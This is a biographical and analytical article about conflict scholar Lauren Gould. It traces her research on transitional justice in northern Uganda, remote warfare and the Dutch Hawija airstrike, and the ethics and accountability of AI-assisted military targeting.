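# Lauren Gould: from international justice in Uganda to remote and algorithmic warfare

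## Education, university posts and doctoral research on Uganda

Lauren Gould is Associate Professor in Conflict Studies at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. Conflict studies is the interdisciplinary study of how organised violence arises, how people justify and sustain it, and how it ends. Gould leads two research programmes at Utrecht. The Intimacies of Remote Warfare (IRW) covers wars that advanced militaries fight largely from a distance. Realities of Algorithmic Warfare (RAW) covers warfare in which data-processing software helps to find, select or attack targets. Her work on RAW and her public argument about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza are relevant to debates about military AI.

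Gould's first degree was in psychology, and her doctoral research was about a civil war in Uganda and the outsiders who tried to end it. She now asks many of the same questions about military technology that she first asked about an international court: who promotes it, whom it harms, and who is accountable for the harm.

### Training and posts

Gould earned a bachelor's degree in social psychology (2006) and a master's in Conflict Studies and Human Rights (2007) at Utrecht University, both cum laude, according to her doctoral thesis, *The Global Justice Assemblage* (Gould, 2016). She became a junior lecturer at the university's Centre for Conflict Studies in September 2008 and began her doctorate in 2009. During her doctorate she also taught at University College Amsterdam in 2013 and in the political science department of the University of Amsterdam in 2015. When she defended her thesis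 on 11 March 2016, she was a lecturer in History of International Relations and Conflict Studies at Utrecht.

Utrecht University later made her an assistant professor and then an associate professor. The dates are hard to establish because the university's pages give different ranks. The newer pages, including the staff page that describes work she finished in 2024, list her as an associate professor. That page doesn't date the promotion, so it can only be placed sometime after 2016.

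Utrecht University also lists her as the leader of a study of Western warfare in Afghanistan and co-supervisor of three doctoral candidates. She co-founded Contesting Governance, a research platform at Utrecht, and sits on the board of the Nuhanovic Foundation, a centre for war reparations. In 2019 and 2020 she took part in the university's Westerdijk Programme for talented female scholars.

Georg Frerks, who created the doctoral position, and Jolle Demmers supervised the thesis. Gould drew heavily on Demmers's writing about how people bring about wars through the way they talk, and the two later studied remote warfare together.

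### Starting from the local

The war the thesis covers began after Yoweri Museveni took power in Uganda in a 1986 military coup and failed to integrate the Acholi, a northern people who had made up most of the old army, into his own forces. Three rebellions followed in the north, the last by Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army (LRA). The LRA claimed to fight for the Acholi but killed and mutilated them, and it filled its ranks with abducted people, many of them children. Meanwhile, the government drove some 90 per cent of Acholi peasants into squalid camps.

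Gould spent twelve months in Uganda: five in 2007, three in 2009, three in 2011 and one in 2015. The five months in 2007 came before her doctorate. She interviewed 176 people, some of them repeatedly over the years to follow how their opinions changed. They included former LRA fighters, civilians who had lived through the war, religious and traditional leaders, lawyers, journalists and officials of international bodies. She also sat in on the peace talks in Juba in 2007 and on meetings in the camps where International Criminal Court (ICC) staff explained their work. The ICC is the permanent court in The Hague that tries genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

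The earliest of the thesis's four articles, written with Cedric Ryngaert, is about transitional justice, the measures a society uses to reckon with past mass abuses, such as trials, truth commissions, amnesties and reparations. Gould and Ryngaert examined whether three such measures in northern Uganda softened hostility between groups enough for people to live side by side again. The measures were the ICC's intervention, a new War Crimes Division of Uganda's High Court, and the plan to write traditional rituals into law. In one of these rituals, *mato oput*, a killer confesses, elders mediate, the killer's side pays compensation, and the ceremony ends with a drink made from a bitter root.

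This was a demanding test because families had members in both groups. Many of the fighters who had attacked Acholi villages were themselves abducted Acholi. Neighbours mostly welcomed them home at first but often shunned them later. Anger at the LRA did not lead people to support the government, whose army had also killed and abused civilians. One former fighter who had become a counsellor told Gould that the LRA and the government were "just two mad people". Gould and Ryngaert concluded that international, national and local priorities differed greatly, and that those who designed the measures often overlooked what people needed for reconciliation. They also stressed the timing of a measure and its impartiality. Impartiality mattered because a court that pursued only the LRA did not address people's grievances against the government.

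### From local causes to competing accounts

Gould had looked for the causes of the war inside Uganda, in hostile identities that needed reconciling. She admits that this approach explained neither why the war continued nor why so many people far from Uganda were arguing over the remedies. In the introduction to her thesis, she calls this her "local trap".

She traces it to an idea she had absorbed without noticing. The political scientist Mary Kaldor had described the civil wars of recent decades as "new wars", which local profiteers of violence start in failing states and which mix combat with crime and human rights abuse. In this view, the causes lie entirely inside the country, and foreign governments, courts and aid agencies come in to help. Gould came to think that the role of these outsiders also needed explaining. People fought over courts and amnesties because whoever controls them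 can say who is guilty of the war, and therefore what others may do about it.

So she turned to what Demmers and others call the critical discursive approach. "Discourse" here means the shared language and images people use to decide what a conflict is about. Its premise is that wars last because the resulting accounts make them acceptable and because institutions are ready to act on those accounts. Gould used the approach to ask what accounts of the war people had produced and spread, which of these had led to court cases and military operations, how those measures worked out for people on the ground, and whose political purposes they served.

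The change affected her fieldwork as well as her theory. She began to interview officials in The Hague and Brussels, with mixed success. The head of the ICC's outreach department in The Hague spoke to her briefly once, in 2011, and then stopped answering her emails, but his counterpart in Uganda became one of her main informants. She found that officials talked most freely at conferences, where they seemed to see her as one of their own. She partly agreed with them, and describes herself as still partly inside the world of transitional justice, where she began, and partly outside it.

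### The assemblage and the surrender of Dominic Ongwen

Gould calls that world the "global justice assemblage". An assemblage is a shifting set of actors, institutions, ideas, laws and technologies that together produce an outcome none of them controls alone. Gould took the term "assemblage" from the anthropologist Tania Li, who had used it to study forest management. In Uganda the set included courts, donor governments, lawyers, charities, United Nations and African Union agencies, military commands and local peace activists, and the laws and doctrines they produced. These groups often worked together and against each other at the same time.

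Gould opens the thesis with a case that makes this concrete. Dominic Ongwen was about ten when the LRA abducted him. He grew up in its ranks and rose to be Kony's second in command. In 2005 the ICC issued a warrant for his arrest, along with others for Kony and fellow commanders, and he became the first former child soldier on its list. In January 2015 he gave himself up in the Central African Republic and came into the hands of American troops. (Some reports had it that rebels caught him first and passed him on.)

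It was unclear where Ongwen would go next. The United States had soldiers in the region helping to hunt the LRA, but it had never ratified the treaty behind the ICC, and many members of Congress remained hostile to the court. The Americans handed Ongwen to the Ugandan army. Museveni had asked the ICC in 2003 to take up the LRA's crimes, but he had since denounced the court as a neo-colonial tool. His government now announced that it would try Ongwen at home, in a division of the High Court that Uganda had created in 2008 to meet the ICC's standards.

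Peace activists in northern Uganda did not want Ongwen put on trial for the time being. They credited his surrender to *Come Home*, a local radio programme that had promised LRA fighters amnesty and a welcome for more than ten years. Ongwen had released 74 women and children six months earlier, and the programme's presenter told Gould that one of his wives had then recorded a message telling him it was safe to return. The activists argued that he should get amnesty and go on air himself, because the commanders still in the bush were watching how he was treated.

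After long negotiations, Ongwen went back to the authorities of the Central African Republic, where he had happened to surrender, and they delivered him to The Hague. ICC representatives celebrated a success for international justice, but the court had no police to carry out its warrant and had relied on states to hand him over. The United States had troops but was not a member of the court. Uganda, which had originally invited the ICC in, had custody of Ongwen and a courtroom.

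This is persuasive as a description, but a list of the assemblage's members does not show how much influence each had. The activists were as much a part of it as the ICC, yet they did not get the amnesty they asked for. Gould partly addresses this by treating an account of the war as dominant to the extent that it has taken the form of money, laws, courts, arrest warrants and military operations, which a researcher can look up. By that measure, the view of Ongwen as a criminal to be tried in The Hague prevailed over the view of him as an abducted child who should come home. It is harder to establish why, and Gould concedes that conclusive evidence about each party's interests is difficult to find.

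### What the court could and could not do

By Gould's account, the dominant response to the war shifted several times between 2005 and 2015. Amnesty and traditional justice gave way to the ICC. In an article with Chrisje Brants and Kees Brants, she examined how the court presented itself to Ugandans. Court staff wanted to present the ICC as above politics, but it had come at the request of one party to the war and had charged only the other. Gould and her co-authors concluded that the ICC may be unable to communicate its ideal image at all, because it must always deny the political image people see in practice.

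As the ICC's standing fell and its suspects stayed free, its supporters put more emphasis on trials in national courts. Under the principle of complementarity, the ICC acts only where a state is unwilling or unable to prosecute. Gould followed the case of Thomas Kwoyelo, the first before Uganda's new war crimes court. Like Ongwen, Kwoyelo was a former child soldier. She found that foreign donors and lawyers had enough power to get the court and its statutes created, but not enough to make the government obey them. Former LRA fighters no longer knew their legal status, and critics found it harder to contest the trial or raise the state's own crimes.

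### Kony 2012

The other response to the ICC's weakness was to send soldiers. The court can name a man as a war criminal in a warrant but has no police to arrest him, so a military operation to catch him can pass for law enforcement. The last article in the thesis traces this reasoning in *Kony 2012*, a 30-minute film that the American charity Invisible Children released online on 5 March 2012. It was viewed more than 76 million times on YouTube within a week, and the campaign raised nearly 10.5 million dollars that year.

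Gould analysed the film using frame analysis, a method from social movement research that separates the problem a campaign describes, the remedy it proposes and the reasons it gives for joining in. In the film, the problem was Kony, whom the film-makers put on a poster with Hitler and Osama bin Laden. The remedy was his capture by the Ugandan army with the help of 100 American military advisers. Viewers were asked to share the film, buy an "action kit" and put up posters so that Washington would not withdraw the advisers. The film-makers left out the Ugandan army's abuses. They used footage from 2003, although the LRA had left Uganda in 2006 and by 2012 had an estimated 250 armed fighters.

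Within three weeks the African Union announced a regional force of 5,000 troops to pursue Kony. In April President Obama said in a speech that the advisers would stay, and he alluded to the film. A year later the United States offered up to five million dollars for information leading to the arrest of Kony or two of his commanders.

The film caused less of this than the sequence of events suggests, and Gould mostly does not claim otherwise. The advisers had been in the region since October 2011, and African governments had been discussing a joint force since 2009. The best evidence of an effect is her interview with an adviser to the African Union's envoy on the LRA, who said that the campaign had brought the attention and pressure needed to launch the force. That supports the view that the film helped to justify a mission already under way and perhaps sped up part of it.

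Few people in northern Uganda saw the film. At a screening in Lira, the audience threw stones at the screen, and at another in Gulu, according to several people who were there, police used tear gas and live ammunition to disperse an angry crowd. Opinion about the mission was more mixed. Many of the rural people whom Gould and a master's student interviewed hoped that American help would finally lead to Kony's capture, but they cared more about schools and health care, and they did not trust the Ugandan army to capture him.

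Gould's claim that the mission did harm across central Africa is less well supported, and she calls her findings tentative. She did fieldwork only in Uganda and relied on other researchers for the neighbouring countries. Her starkest figure is the more than 865 civilians whom the LRA killed in 2008 and 2009, after a failed Ugandan-led offensive with American support. These killings are good evidence of what such operations can set off, but they happened before the 2012 film and so cannot be a result of it. Her suggestion that oil drew the Americans in is weaker still, because she shows that Washington had interests in the region but does not tie them to this operation. Her argument about Uganda is stronger, since operations against the LRA brought Museveni's army at least 30 million dollars a year and gave him grounds for sending troops across his borders. Gould later studied the American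 role in the hunt for Kony again, as an instance of remote warfare.

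## Remote warfare and the Hawija airstrike

In the hunt for Joseph Kony, American advisers left most of the searching and fighting to African soldiers. Demmers and Gould came to see this as typical of how Western states now intervene abroad. They call this approach remote warfare, in which states replace large ground forces with air and drone strikes, special forces, contractors and the training of local partners.

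Remote warfare is a broader term than drone warfare, since it also covers attacks by piloted aircraft, such as the Dutch bombing of the Iraqi town of Hawija in 2015. It also differs from proxy war, in which a state pays or arms others to fight on its behalf. A state that wages remote warfare may do that, but it may also kill from the air itself. Either way, its own soldiers face far less risk than their opponents. Demmers and Gould point out in *Remote Warfare and its Discontents* that much of the work still happens at close quarters, including training with other armies, forming alliances, and building airfields and supply depots.

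### Liquid warfare and the trouble with labels

Demmers and Gould returned to the Kony case in "An Assemblage Approach to Liquid Warfare", a 2018 article in *Security Dialogue*, this time focusing on US Africa Command, the American military headquarters for operations on the continent. The word "liquid" comes from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who thought that modern power avoids the burden of holding territory. Demmers and Gould use "liquid warfare" to mean flexible, open-ended operations that move from place to place and depend on remote technology, contractors and local armies. The intervening state does not try to govern the people in the places where it operates.

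Gould's thesis used the idea of an assemblage to describe the courts, donors, activists and armies that fought over what justice for Uganda should mean. The idea applies easily to the military operation in the article, whose participants had different reasons for taking part and needed only one shared purpose, catching Kony. This helps to explain why the American operation lasted from 2011 to 2017 although nobody caught him. Museveni's army, for example, gained from the hunt whether or not it succeeded. But if an operation has no fixed aim, it is hard to say what evidence would show that it had failed, or that the theory was wrong about it.

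Critics find the broader label of "remote warfare" too loose. It covers both bombing a city and giving a militia pick-up trucks, so it may not explain much about either. Other scholars were already using "surrogate warfare", "vicarious warfare" and "transnational shadow wars" to mean much the same thing. In 2021 Rubrick Biegon, Vladimir Rauta and Tom Watts discussed the problem in a *Defence Studies* article, using its title to ask whether remote warfare was a "buzzword or buzzkill".

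Demmers and Gould do little to defend the term. They set aside the competing labels and ask why states fight in this way and how it affects politics at home. A loose term is good enough for that purpose, since a bombing campaign and a secret aid programme can both escape a parliament's attention. It is much less useful for working out how many civilians a particular method kills, which requires distinguishing between methods.

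### The remote warfare paradox

Demmers and Gould make the political argument most fully in "The Remote Warfare Paradox", a chapter in *Remote Warfare* (2021), edited by McKay, Watson and Karlshøj-Pedersen. The chapter builds on Immanuel Kant's 1795 claim that people who must fight a war and pay for it themselves will be slow to start one. Elected leaders have a similar reason for caution, because deaths among their own troops turn voters against them. Air strikes and local partners let leaders avoid those deaths and fight wars that the public barely notices. This removes the caution that Kant relied on, and Demmers and Gould expect democracies to become more prone to war as a result.

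Other scholars attribute the shift to new technology, or to the need to copy the loose networks in which armed groups now operate. Demmers and Gould accept that both contributed, along with technology companies' profits, but they think the fear of casualties is the main cause.

They give two examples of how governments keep such wars away from parliaments. Under the 1973 War Powers Resolution, the US president has to withdraw from "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress approves them. When the United States was bombing Libya in 2011, White House lawyers argued that these were not hostilities, since there were no American ground troops and no serious risk of American casualties. In 2015 the Dutch parliament allowed the foreign ministry to give non-lethal aid to moderate militias in Syria, provided they respected humanitarian law. In 2018 the newspaper *Trouw* revealed that more than 22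 militias had received trucks, laptops and uniforms worth 25 million euros, and that the ministry knew some of them had abused human rights. The ministry then classified the programme.

Scrutiny can fail even when the information is public. In 2017 a US-led coalition bombarded Raqqa, a Syrian city held by Islamic State (IS), and immediately afterwards acknowledged 23 civilian casualties. Amnesty International and Airwars, a group that monitors air strikes, recruited more than 3,000 online volunteers to trace the destruction. They combined this work with social media posts and two years of investigation on the ground to build a database of more than 1,600 reported civilian deaths, and could name 641 of the dead. The coalition accepted 159 deaths. According to Demmers and Gould, the international media hardly covered the bombing at the time, and when they reported the count two years later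 they included the coalition's justification. Demmers and Gould also object to the way coalition commanders praised the precision of their strikes, because they think people who believe their side kills carefully find it hard to care about the victims.

There is fairly good evidence that remote warfare weakens scrutiny, but less evidence that it will lead to more wars. Demmers and Gould present the second claim as a conjecture and do not compare how often democracies went to war before and after these methods spread. Their strongest example is Libya. Congress was unlikely to authorise that war, and the lawyers' argument for proceeding without its approval would have failed if the president had sent ground troops. Demmers and Gould also warn of blowback, in which enemies who cannot reach the soldiers may attack civilians in Western cities instead. They want parliaments to examine any intervention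 that physically harms people, whoever runs the risk.

### The Intimacies of Remote Warfare programme

Demmers and Gould founded IRW to collect the evidence this kind of public debate would need. Utrecht University lists its start as 5 December 2017, the day before a two-day conference of the same name. The programme covers the politics, technology and economics of remote warfare, along with blowback and civilian harm. Civilian harm means civilian deaths and injuries, and wider damage to civilians' homes, livelihoods, services and mental health. IRW publishes academic work, makes podcasts and documentaries, runs a summer school and drafts policy recommendations.

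Several of its funders are part of the university: the Utrecht Centre for Global Challenges (UGlobe), the research theme Institutions for Open Societies (IOS), and Contesting Governance, the platform that Gould co-founded. The others are the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the Knowledge Management Fund (KMF), which supported the conference. The KMF is part of a research platform on security and the rule of law financed by the Dutch foreign ministry, so the government indirectly funded some of this research into state secrecy.

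Dutch secrecy was already a main topic at the conference. Official data suggested that the Netherlands had at times been the fourth most active member of the coalition against IS. Yet its defence ministry had refused every freedom of information request about its strikes between 2014 and 2016 and would not publish their places, dates or targets, including those of the Hawija strike. Outsiders therefore could not check these strikes against the almost 500 civilian casualty incidents reported in that period.

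### What happened in Hawija

On the night of 2 to 3 June 2015, Dutch F-16s bombed an IS car bomb factory in Hawija. The explosives inside set off a second, much larger blast that destroyed the surrounding residential area. The public learned that the Netherlands was responsible only in 2019, when the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC revealed it.

From 2020 to 2022, Demmers and Gould studied the airstrike's effects with PAX and Al-Ghad, an Iraqi organisation. The team interviewed 159 people in Hawija and combined their accounts with publicly available evidence, such as social media posts. Gould's students analysed Iraqis' online reactions and helped work through the interviews. The team also wanted to know whom the people of Hawija held responsible.

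Their main contribution was to study the harm that continued after the night of the explosion, which they call "reverberating" effects. These include lost income, broken infrastructure, displacement and other damage. The effects made each other worse. The explosion had wrecked the electricity supply, so wounded people could not get medical care, and they could not leave to look for it because IS still controlled the town. In Utrecht University's *There is no such thing as 'clean' warfare*, Gould says that eight years later people were still out of work because of their injuries. An aerial assessment could record the ruined buildings but would miss nearly all of these effects.

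The study also established that at least 85 civilians had died. In a February 2026 letter to parliament, the Ministerie van Defensie's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2026), the defence minister still gave the number as at least 70, so the statement on Gould's project page that it "is now officially recognized" that the blast killed 85 isn't quite right. Members of parliament do use the higher figure. In a June 2026 debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Addendum op het rapport van de Commissie van onderzoek wapeninzet Hawija*, Kati Piri cited 85 deaths and another member cited "at least 85".

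PAX is not a neutral party, since it campaigns on civilian harm and paid for the fieldwork. But the gap between "at least 70" and "at least 85" is much smaller than the one in Raqqa, where the monitors' count was ten times the coalition's. The Dutch dispute is mostly about what officials knew and what the state owes the survivors.

### Denial, secrecy and ignorance

Gould says that the Netherlands and its allies used three strategies to keep civilian casualties out of public debate. They first denied that there were any. Then they said they could not share what they knew for security reasons. When they could no longer defend either position, they said they did not know how many civilians had died and could never find out.

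Gould and Nora Stel, another conflict scholar, developed the idea of strategic ignorance in a 2022 article in *Security Dialogue* about Hawija. It means not knowing, or claiming not to know, in a way that is politically useful. A government that says it does not know is harder to challenge than one that issues a denial or keeps a secret, because it has made no claim to disprove and has no document to leak or release. If nobody in a ministry asks how many people died, its officials can truthfully say that they have no number.

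The best support for this idea comes from the dispute over compensation after the article, in which the government cited a lack of information that it had chosen not to collect. In 2020 it decided to pay for projects in Hawija rather than compensate individual victims, partly because it thought it would be almost impossible to find out who had suffered what. PAX, Utrecht University and the Iraqi foundation Ashor had meanwhile compiled files on victims. A member of parliament asked why the ministry had never requested them. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), who followed Brekelmans as defence minister, replied in *Beantwoording schriftelijke vragen van het lid Dobbe (SP)* that the 2020 decision had ruled out individual payments, so the ministry had taken no steps towards making them. The ministry also knew of a compensation office in Kirkuk that handles such claims, but had not contacted it about the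 victims.

On 30 June 2026 parliament adopted a motion, *Gewijzigde motie van het lid Piri c.s* (Piri, Dobbe and Van Baarle, 2026), asking the government to examine payments in well-documented cases, such as those with certified death certificates dated 3 June 2015. The minister declined two weeks later, and again on 31 August in *Antwoord van minister Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (Defensie)* (Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, 2026). In the second reply, the minister said that the practical objections were not decisive, and that the main reason was that the government considers the strike lawful and does not want to create an expectation of payment after every lawful attack. The Netherlands did offer money to relatives after two strikes in Mosul, where it concluded in hindsight that there had been no legitimate military target. The government's formal case for refusing therefore does not depend on ignorance, although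 ignorance made the refusal easier to defend.

The events of June 2015 fit the theory less well, because officials knew a good deal that they kept secret from parliament. Within hours of the strike, the Dutch detachment commander phoned the ministry to say there might be civilian casualties. On 9 June the defence minister and senior staff watched a compilation of footage. A commission of inquiry later concluded that it must have been clear to them that civilian deaths were extremely likely.

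Routine paperwork can also create ignorance about civilian harm, even when no one hides anything. A separate inquiry into the commander's conduct reviewed more than 500 after-action reports from the Dutch air campaign and found suspected civilian casualties recorded in only one. Crews and commanders had consistently reported only what they or a coalition partner could observe. The inquiry cleared the commander because he had filled in the form the same way as everyone else.

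Some ignorance is simply the result of disorder. The ministry told the commission of inquiry that F-16 footage from the morning after the strike had been overwritten, but it was in the ministry's archives all along. A second commission, under Harm Brouwer, found no sign that anyone had withheld it on purpose and blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor archiving. The footage's absence was convenient for the ministry, but that doesn't prove intent. To show that ignorance is strategic, a researcher needs evidence that officials could have found out and decided not to. The compensation files provide such evidence, but the lost footage probably does not.

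### What changed at the ministry

From 2020 to 2024 IRW took part in a "Road Map" process, a series of talks with the defence ministry about transparency. Amnesty International, Airwars, PAX and the Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC) also participated. Gould joined in the belief that a report and some press interviews would not change policy unless the researchers also talked to the people who made it.

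Utrecht University says the process led to a new team for the protection of civilians, an online portal for reporting civilian casualties, and new rules on transparency and accountability. It also says it was no coincidence that the ministry announced its new transparency policy the same week the Hawija report came out.

Official documents confirm part of this. In his letter of February 2026 the minister, Ruben Brekelmans, wrote that the ministry had set up a reporting point and had tightened and published its procedure for handling reports of suspected civilian casualties. He mentioned neither the Road Map nor the research. He traced another change, the rule that parliament must be told within a week when the ministry opens an internal investigation into suspected civilian casualties, to agreements with parliament in 2020, two years before the Hawija report. By 2020 the press had exposed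 the strike and parliament knew that it had been misinformed, so the ministry would have been under pressure to change even without any academic study. The research and the talks probably influenced what the new procedures look like, but it is harder to show that they caused the ministry to introduce them.

The government set up the commission of inquiry in 2020 under Winnie Sorgdrager, a former justice minister, and it reported on 27 January 2025. It found that the Netherlands had failed to build up its own intelligence before bombing and had repeatedly given parliament wrong or incomplete information. It also judged the compensation too little and too late. The missing footage turned up two months later, and the commission reopened its work. It concluded in an addendum of January 2026 that the ministry's conduct had obstructed parliamentary control to an unacceptable degree.

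The government apologised in 2025 for the unintended consequences of the strike, and Brekelmans repeated the apology in Hawija on 15 January 2026. The government has spent nearly 4.5 million euros on two projects there and promised about 10 million more. Some members of parliament object that many of the victims no longer live in the town. The affair does not fit the remote warfare paradox neatly. No Dutch soldier died at Hawija, yet the strike has occupied parliament for years. But it took journalists four years to bring it to light, and the survivors have still received no individual payments.

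### The victims' case

The survivors have also sued the Dutch state. NL Times' *Iraqis sue Dutch State for 2015 bombing of residential area* (2022) described eleven claimants who had lost eleven relatives, nine of them children. Their lawyer, Liesbeth Zegveld, argues that the state took an unacceptable risk of disproportionate harm to civilians. Gould's project page calls the Hawija research "central evidence" in the case.

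The state's defence is that its military could not have known that the bombing would hit civilians. After a hearing in October 2023, the District Court in The Hague issued an interim judgment on 17 January 2024 ordering the state to explain itself further and produce documents, according to the Nuhanovic Foundation's case page, *Victims of Hawija bombing vs State of The Netherlands*. (Gould sits on the foundation's board.) The order concerns what Dutch planners knew before the strike. The interviews in Hawija can show how much harm the bombing did, but not what the planners knew.

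The court had not given a final judgment by the summer of 2026. In July the Ministerie van Defensie's *Reactie motie lid Piri (PRO), juni 2026* (2026) restated the government's position that the Netherlands is responsible for the consequences of a lawful attack but not liable for them. In an internal memo the same day, the ministry conceded that a ruling might still lead to individual damages. At the end of August the minister still treated the case as open.

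## The move to algorithmic warfare: programme, collaborators and funding

The Hawija lawsuit depends largely on what Dutch planners knew about their target. Since late 2022, Gould has studied algorithmic warfare, in which software helps to provide information about targets and to select or attack them. The term is broad, and the review article *Algorithmic Warfare* covers automated, autonomous and AI technologies.

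Much of the current argument is about AI decision-support systems, software that recommends targets or actions to military staff, who formally take the decision. Such a system might sift drone footage, satellite images and intercepted communications and produce a list of suspected fighters or buildings. Unlike a fully autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the attack, a decision-support system keeps a "human in the loop", a person who must approve its output before the military uses force. How much this protects civilians depends on whether that person has the time and information to reject a recommendation.

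Autonomous weapons have received more attention than decision-support software. Jessica Dorsey, a Utrecht lawyer who leads RAW with Gould, has tried to correct this with Marta Bo of the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, point out that scholars have written comparatively little about the software, although armed forces increasingly use it to choose targets. States have an international forum for regulating autonomous weapons, but no comparable one for decision-support software.

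### How RAW grew out of IRW

RAW began within IRW in December 2022. In an early description, Utrecht University said that Gould, Dorsey and Dennis Jansen, a doctoral candidate, ran the project. In February 2023 they took part in a RAW session at the first global summit on responsible military AI, which the Dutch government hosted in The Hague. The think tank HCSS (2023), whose research director also spoke there, listed Gould and Dorsey as project leaders and Gould as an assistant professor, so her promotion probably came later.

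The original questions were about who develops these systems, how operators learn to use them, how autonomous they really are, where armies try them out and how states should regulate them. Another was what problems people think the technology will solve. Gould had asked a similar question about the proposed remedies for the war in Uganda.

The current programme description, Utrecht University's *Realities of Algorithmic Warfare*, adds Gaza to the battlefields and civilian harm to the questions it covers. It also lists Habsora, Israeli software that recommends targets, alongside drone swarms and loitering munitions, which circle an area until they strike. All of them can identify targets, but the list obscures the difference between recommending an attack and carrying one out. That difference matters to a programme about accountability because when software only recommends an attack, an officer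 has approved the target.

RAW works with AutoNorms at the University of Southern Denmark, a project on remote warfare at Royal Holloway in London, and the political theorist Elke Schwarz. Its partners also include PAX, Airwars and Amnesty International, which took part in the talks with the Dutch defence ministry.

Gould brought her interest in distance and her broad idea of civilian harm from IRW to her work on algorithmic warfare. *Dr. Lauren Gould*, her profile at NIOD, the Dutch institute for war studies, describes autonomous weapons as "the next level of remoteness". Data, commercial suppliers and speed were new to her work. In Utrecht University's *Does AI really reduce casualties in war?*, Gould says that armed forces in Gaza and Ukraine increasingly work with companies such as Google, Microsoft and Palantir, and that AI accelerates the kill chain, the steps from identifying a target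 to attacking it.

She also thinks the companies make it harder to hold anyone responsible. In her work on Hawija, she studied how governments avoided questions about civilian deaths. Now, she says, officers often blame the technology, companies say they cannot control how armies use it, and governments often deny using it. She gives no examples in the interview. Commanders remain legally responsible for their attacks whatever software they use, but in practice it is hard to find out who did what, especially when a private company owns part of the evidence.

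### Hoijtink, Arentze and the making of military software

Marijn Hoijtink, an associate professor at the University of Antwerp, came to the subject by studying companies. Her 2016 doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam was on profit and risk in European security. She then used interviews, archives and visits to military trade fairs to study how engineers design autonomous weapons. According to the University of Antwerp, her current project, PLATFORM WARS, examines how companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Amazon affect how wars are fought and regulated.

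Hoijtink draws on science and technology studies, whose researchers treat a technology as the outcome of arguments among the people who make, buy and use it. This fits well with Gould's assemblage approach. Before RAW began, Hoijtink and Gould had worked together on the Prototype Warfare project with Jansen and Jack Davies, another doctoral candidate. Hoijtink (2022), in *‘Prototype warfare’*, had examined how Western militaries use the idea to speed up experiments with new technology.

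Their most detailed joint study is about the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre (LIMC), a Dutch army data centre. Data scientists, programmers and behavioural analysts started work at the new centre, on a military base, in March 2020, a week after the government announced the first national Covid-19 lockdown. They collected online information about the pandemic and used algorithms to analyse and predict public sentiment. They had no legal basis for collecting data on Dutch citizens, as military lawyers warned them. The work continued until November, when *NRC* exposed it and the defence minister, Ank Bijleveld, stopped it.

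After a freedom of information request by the newspaper, the government released more than 400 emails, minutes and orders. For *Innovating Algorithmic Warfare* (2023), Gould, Hoijtink and colleagues coded 1,600 pages of this material to find out how the centre had survived so much internal opposition. They adapted six "practices of assemblage" from Tania Li, whose work Gould had used in her thesis. One of these, "anti-politics", is the practice of closing down an argument by treating a political question as a technical one. At LIMC, commanders could present an activity of doubtful legality as an experiment the army needed to learn from.

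Gould and her co-authors identify three features that held the centre together: an entrepreneurial view of warfare, informal networks outside the military hierarchy, and constant experimentation. They say they drew these from the documents. But Utrecht University had defined Prototype Warfare by the same three features while Hoijtink was still at her previous university in Amsterdam. The team may have drawn that definition partly from LIMC, or it may have gone to the documents with the categories already in mind. Either way, the evidence of informality and resistance is strong, but it is less clear that these three features explain the centre better than others would.

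LIMC is also a borderline case of algorithmic warfare, because it did not select anyone for attack. Gould and her co-authors include it because the defence ministry wanted to use the same capabilities in combat, and defined "information manoeuvre" as using information to "act and fight". The case shows how an army can develop such tools while evading legal and parliamentary control, but not how they affect civilians in war.

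Linde Arentze, a doctoral candidate whom Gould co-supervises, works on military history, remote warfare and military AI. She is the other researcher on Gould's Afghanistan project. With Gould and Hoijtink she wrote a 2024 book chapter about drone swarms and the partnership between the Dutch defence ministry and the company Avalor AI. They place both in a "military-industrial-commercial complex", a term that adds commercial technology firms to the "military-industrial complex" of armies and arms makers. According to Utrecht University's account of the chapter, Avalor AI's Korthals Altes hoped his new partners would supply the ministry "when the war is over". The benefit to Ukraine seemed limited, since drones could only partly replace the artillery it lacked.

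The three have since written "Tracing Algorithmic Harm", a 2026 article in *Critical Studies on Security* that follows military AI from technology companies through its deployment to the people it affects.

### Dorsey on proportionality and numbers

Dorsey, an assistant professor of international law, has worked on drone warfare for more than 15 years. She is on the executive board of Airwars and is managing editor of the international law blog *Opinio Juris*. She is also an expert member of a global commission on military AI that the Dutch government launched at the 2023 summit. Her policy note for the commission, *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025), discusses AI and the "reasonable commander", a hypothetical officer whom lawyers use as the standard for judging a real commander's decisions.

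Dorsey develops the argument in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting?* (*International Review of the Red Cross*, 2026). Under the law of war, the rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule contains no formula, so a commander has to judge each case in good faith on the information available. Dorsey stresses that the commander must first take all feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians. The commander should then weigh only the remaining, unavoidable harm against the military advantage.

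Gould is concerned with "quantification logics", her term for translating complex legal and ethical judgements into numbers or statistical models. These logics are older than AI. During the Vietnam War, the United States used its Hamlet Evaluation System to measure pacification by indicators such as enemy presence and government control. The figures looked objective but depended on subjective and sometimes manipulated reports.

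A later example is the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which an American commander had to ask a superior for approval. It was meant to trigger a review, not to define what was lawful. Dorsey thinks the number still works as an anchor, so that officers begin to treat any lower figure as acceptable. The Pentagon had removed these values from its doctrine by 2018, but she sees their influence in later military practice. A cut-off could also have the opposite effect, since a value of zero sends every strike expected to kill a civilian to a higher commander.

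Dorsey also notes that models for estimating damage often leave out reverberating effects and secondary explosions like the one at Hawija. A better model could include these, but Dorsey's objection would remain, because someone would still have to decide whether the predicted harm is excessive.

She thinks AI decision-support systems strengthen these habits by working faster and on a larger scale. Officers may trust a recommendation too readily, which psychologists call automation bias, or lose the skill to judge a target unaided. As evidence for the loss of skill, she cites a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer after using AI support. The study makes the risk plausible, but it is not evidence about targeting staff. She also argues that AI cannot grasp context as a commander can, a claim likely to become outdated quickly as the systems improve. Her point about responsibility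 is more durable, because a commander still has a duty to judge the attack even when the recommendation is accurate.

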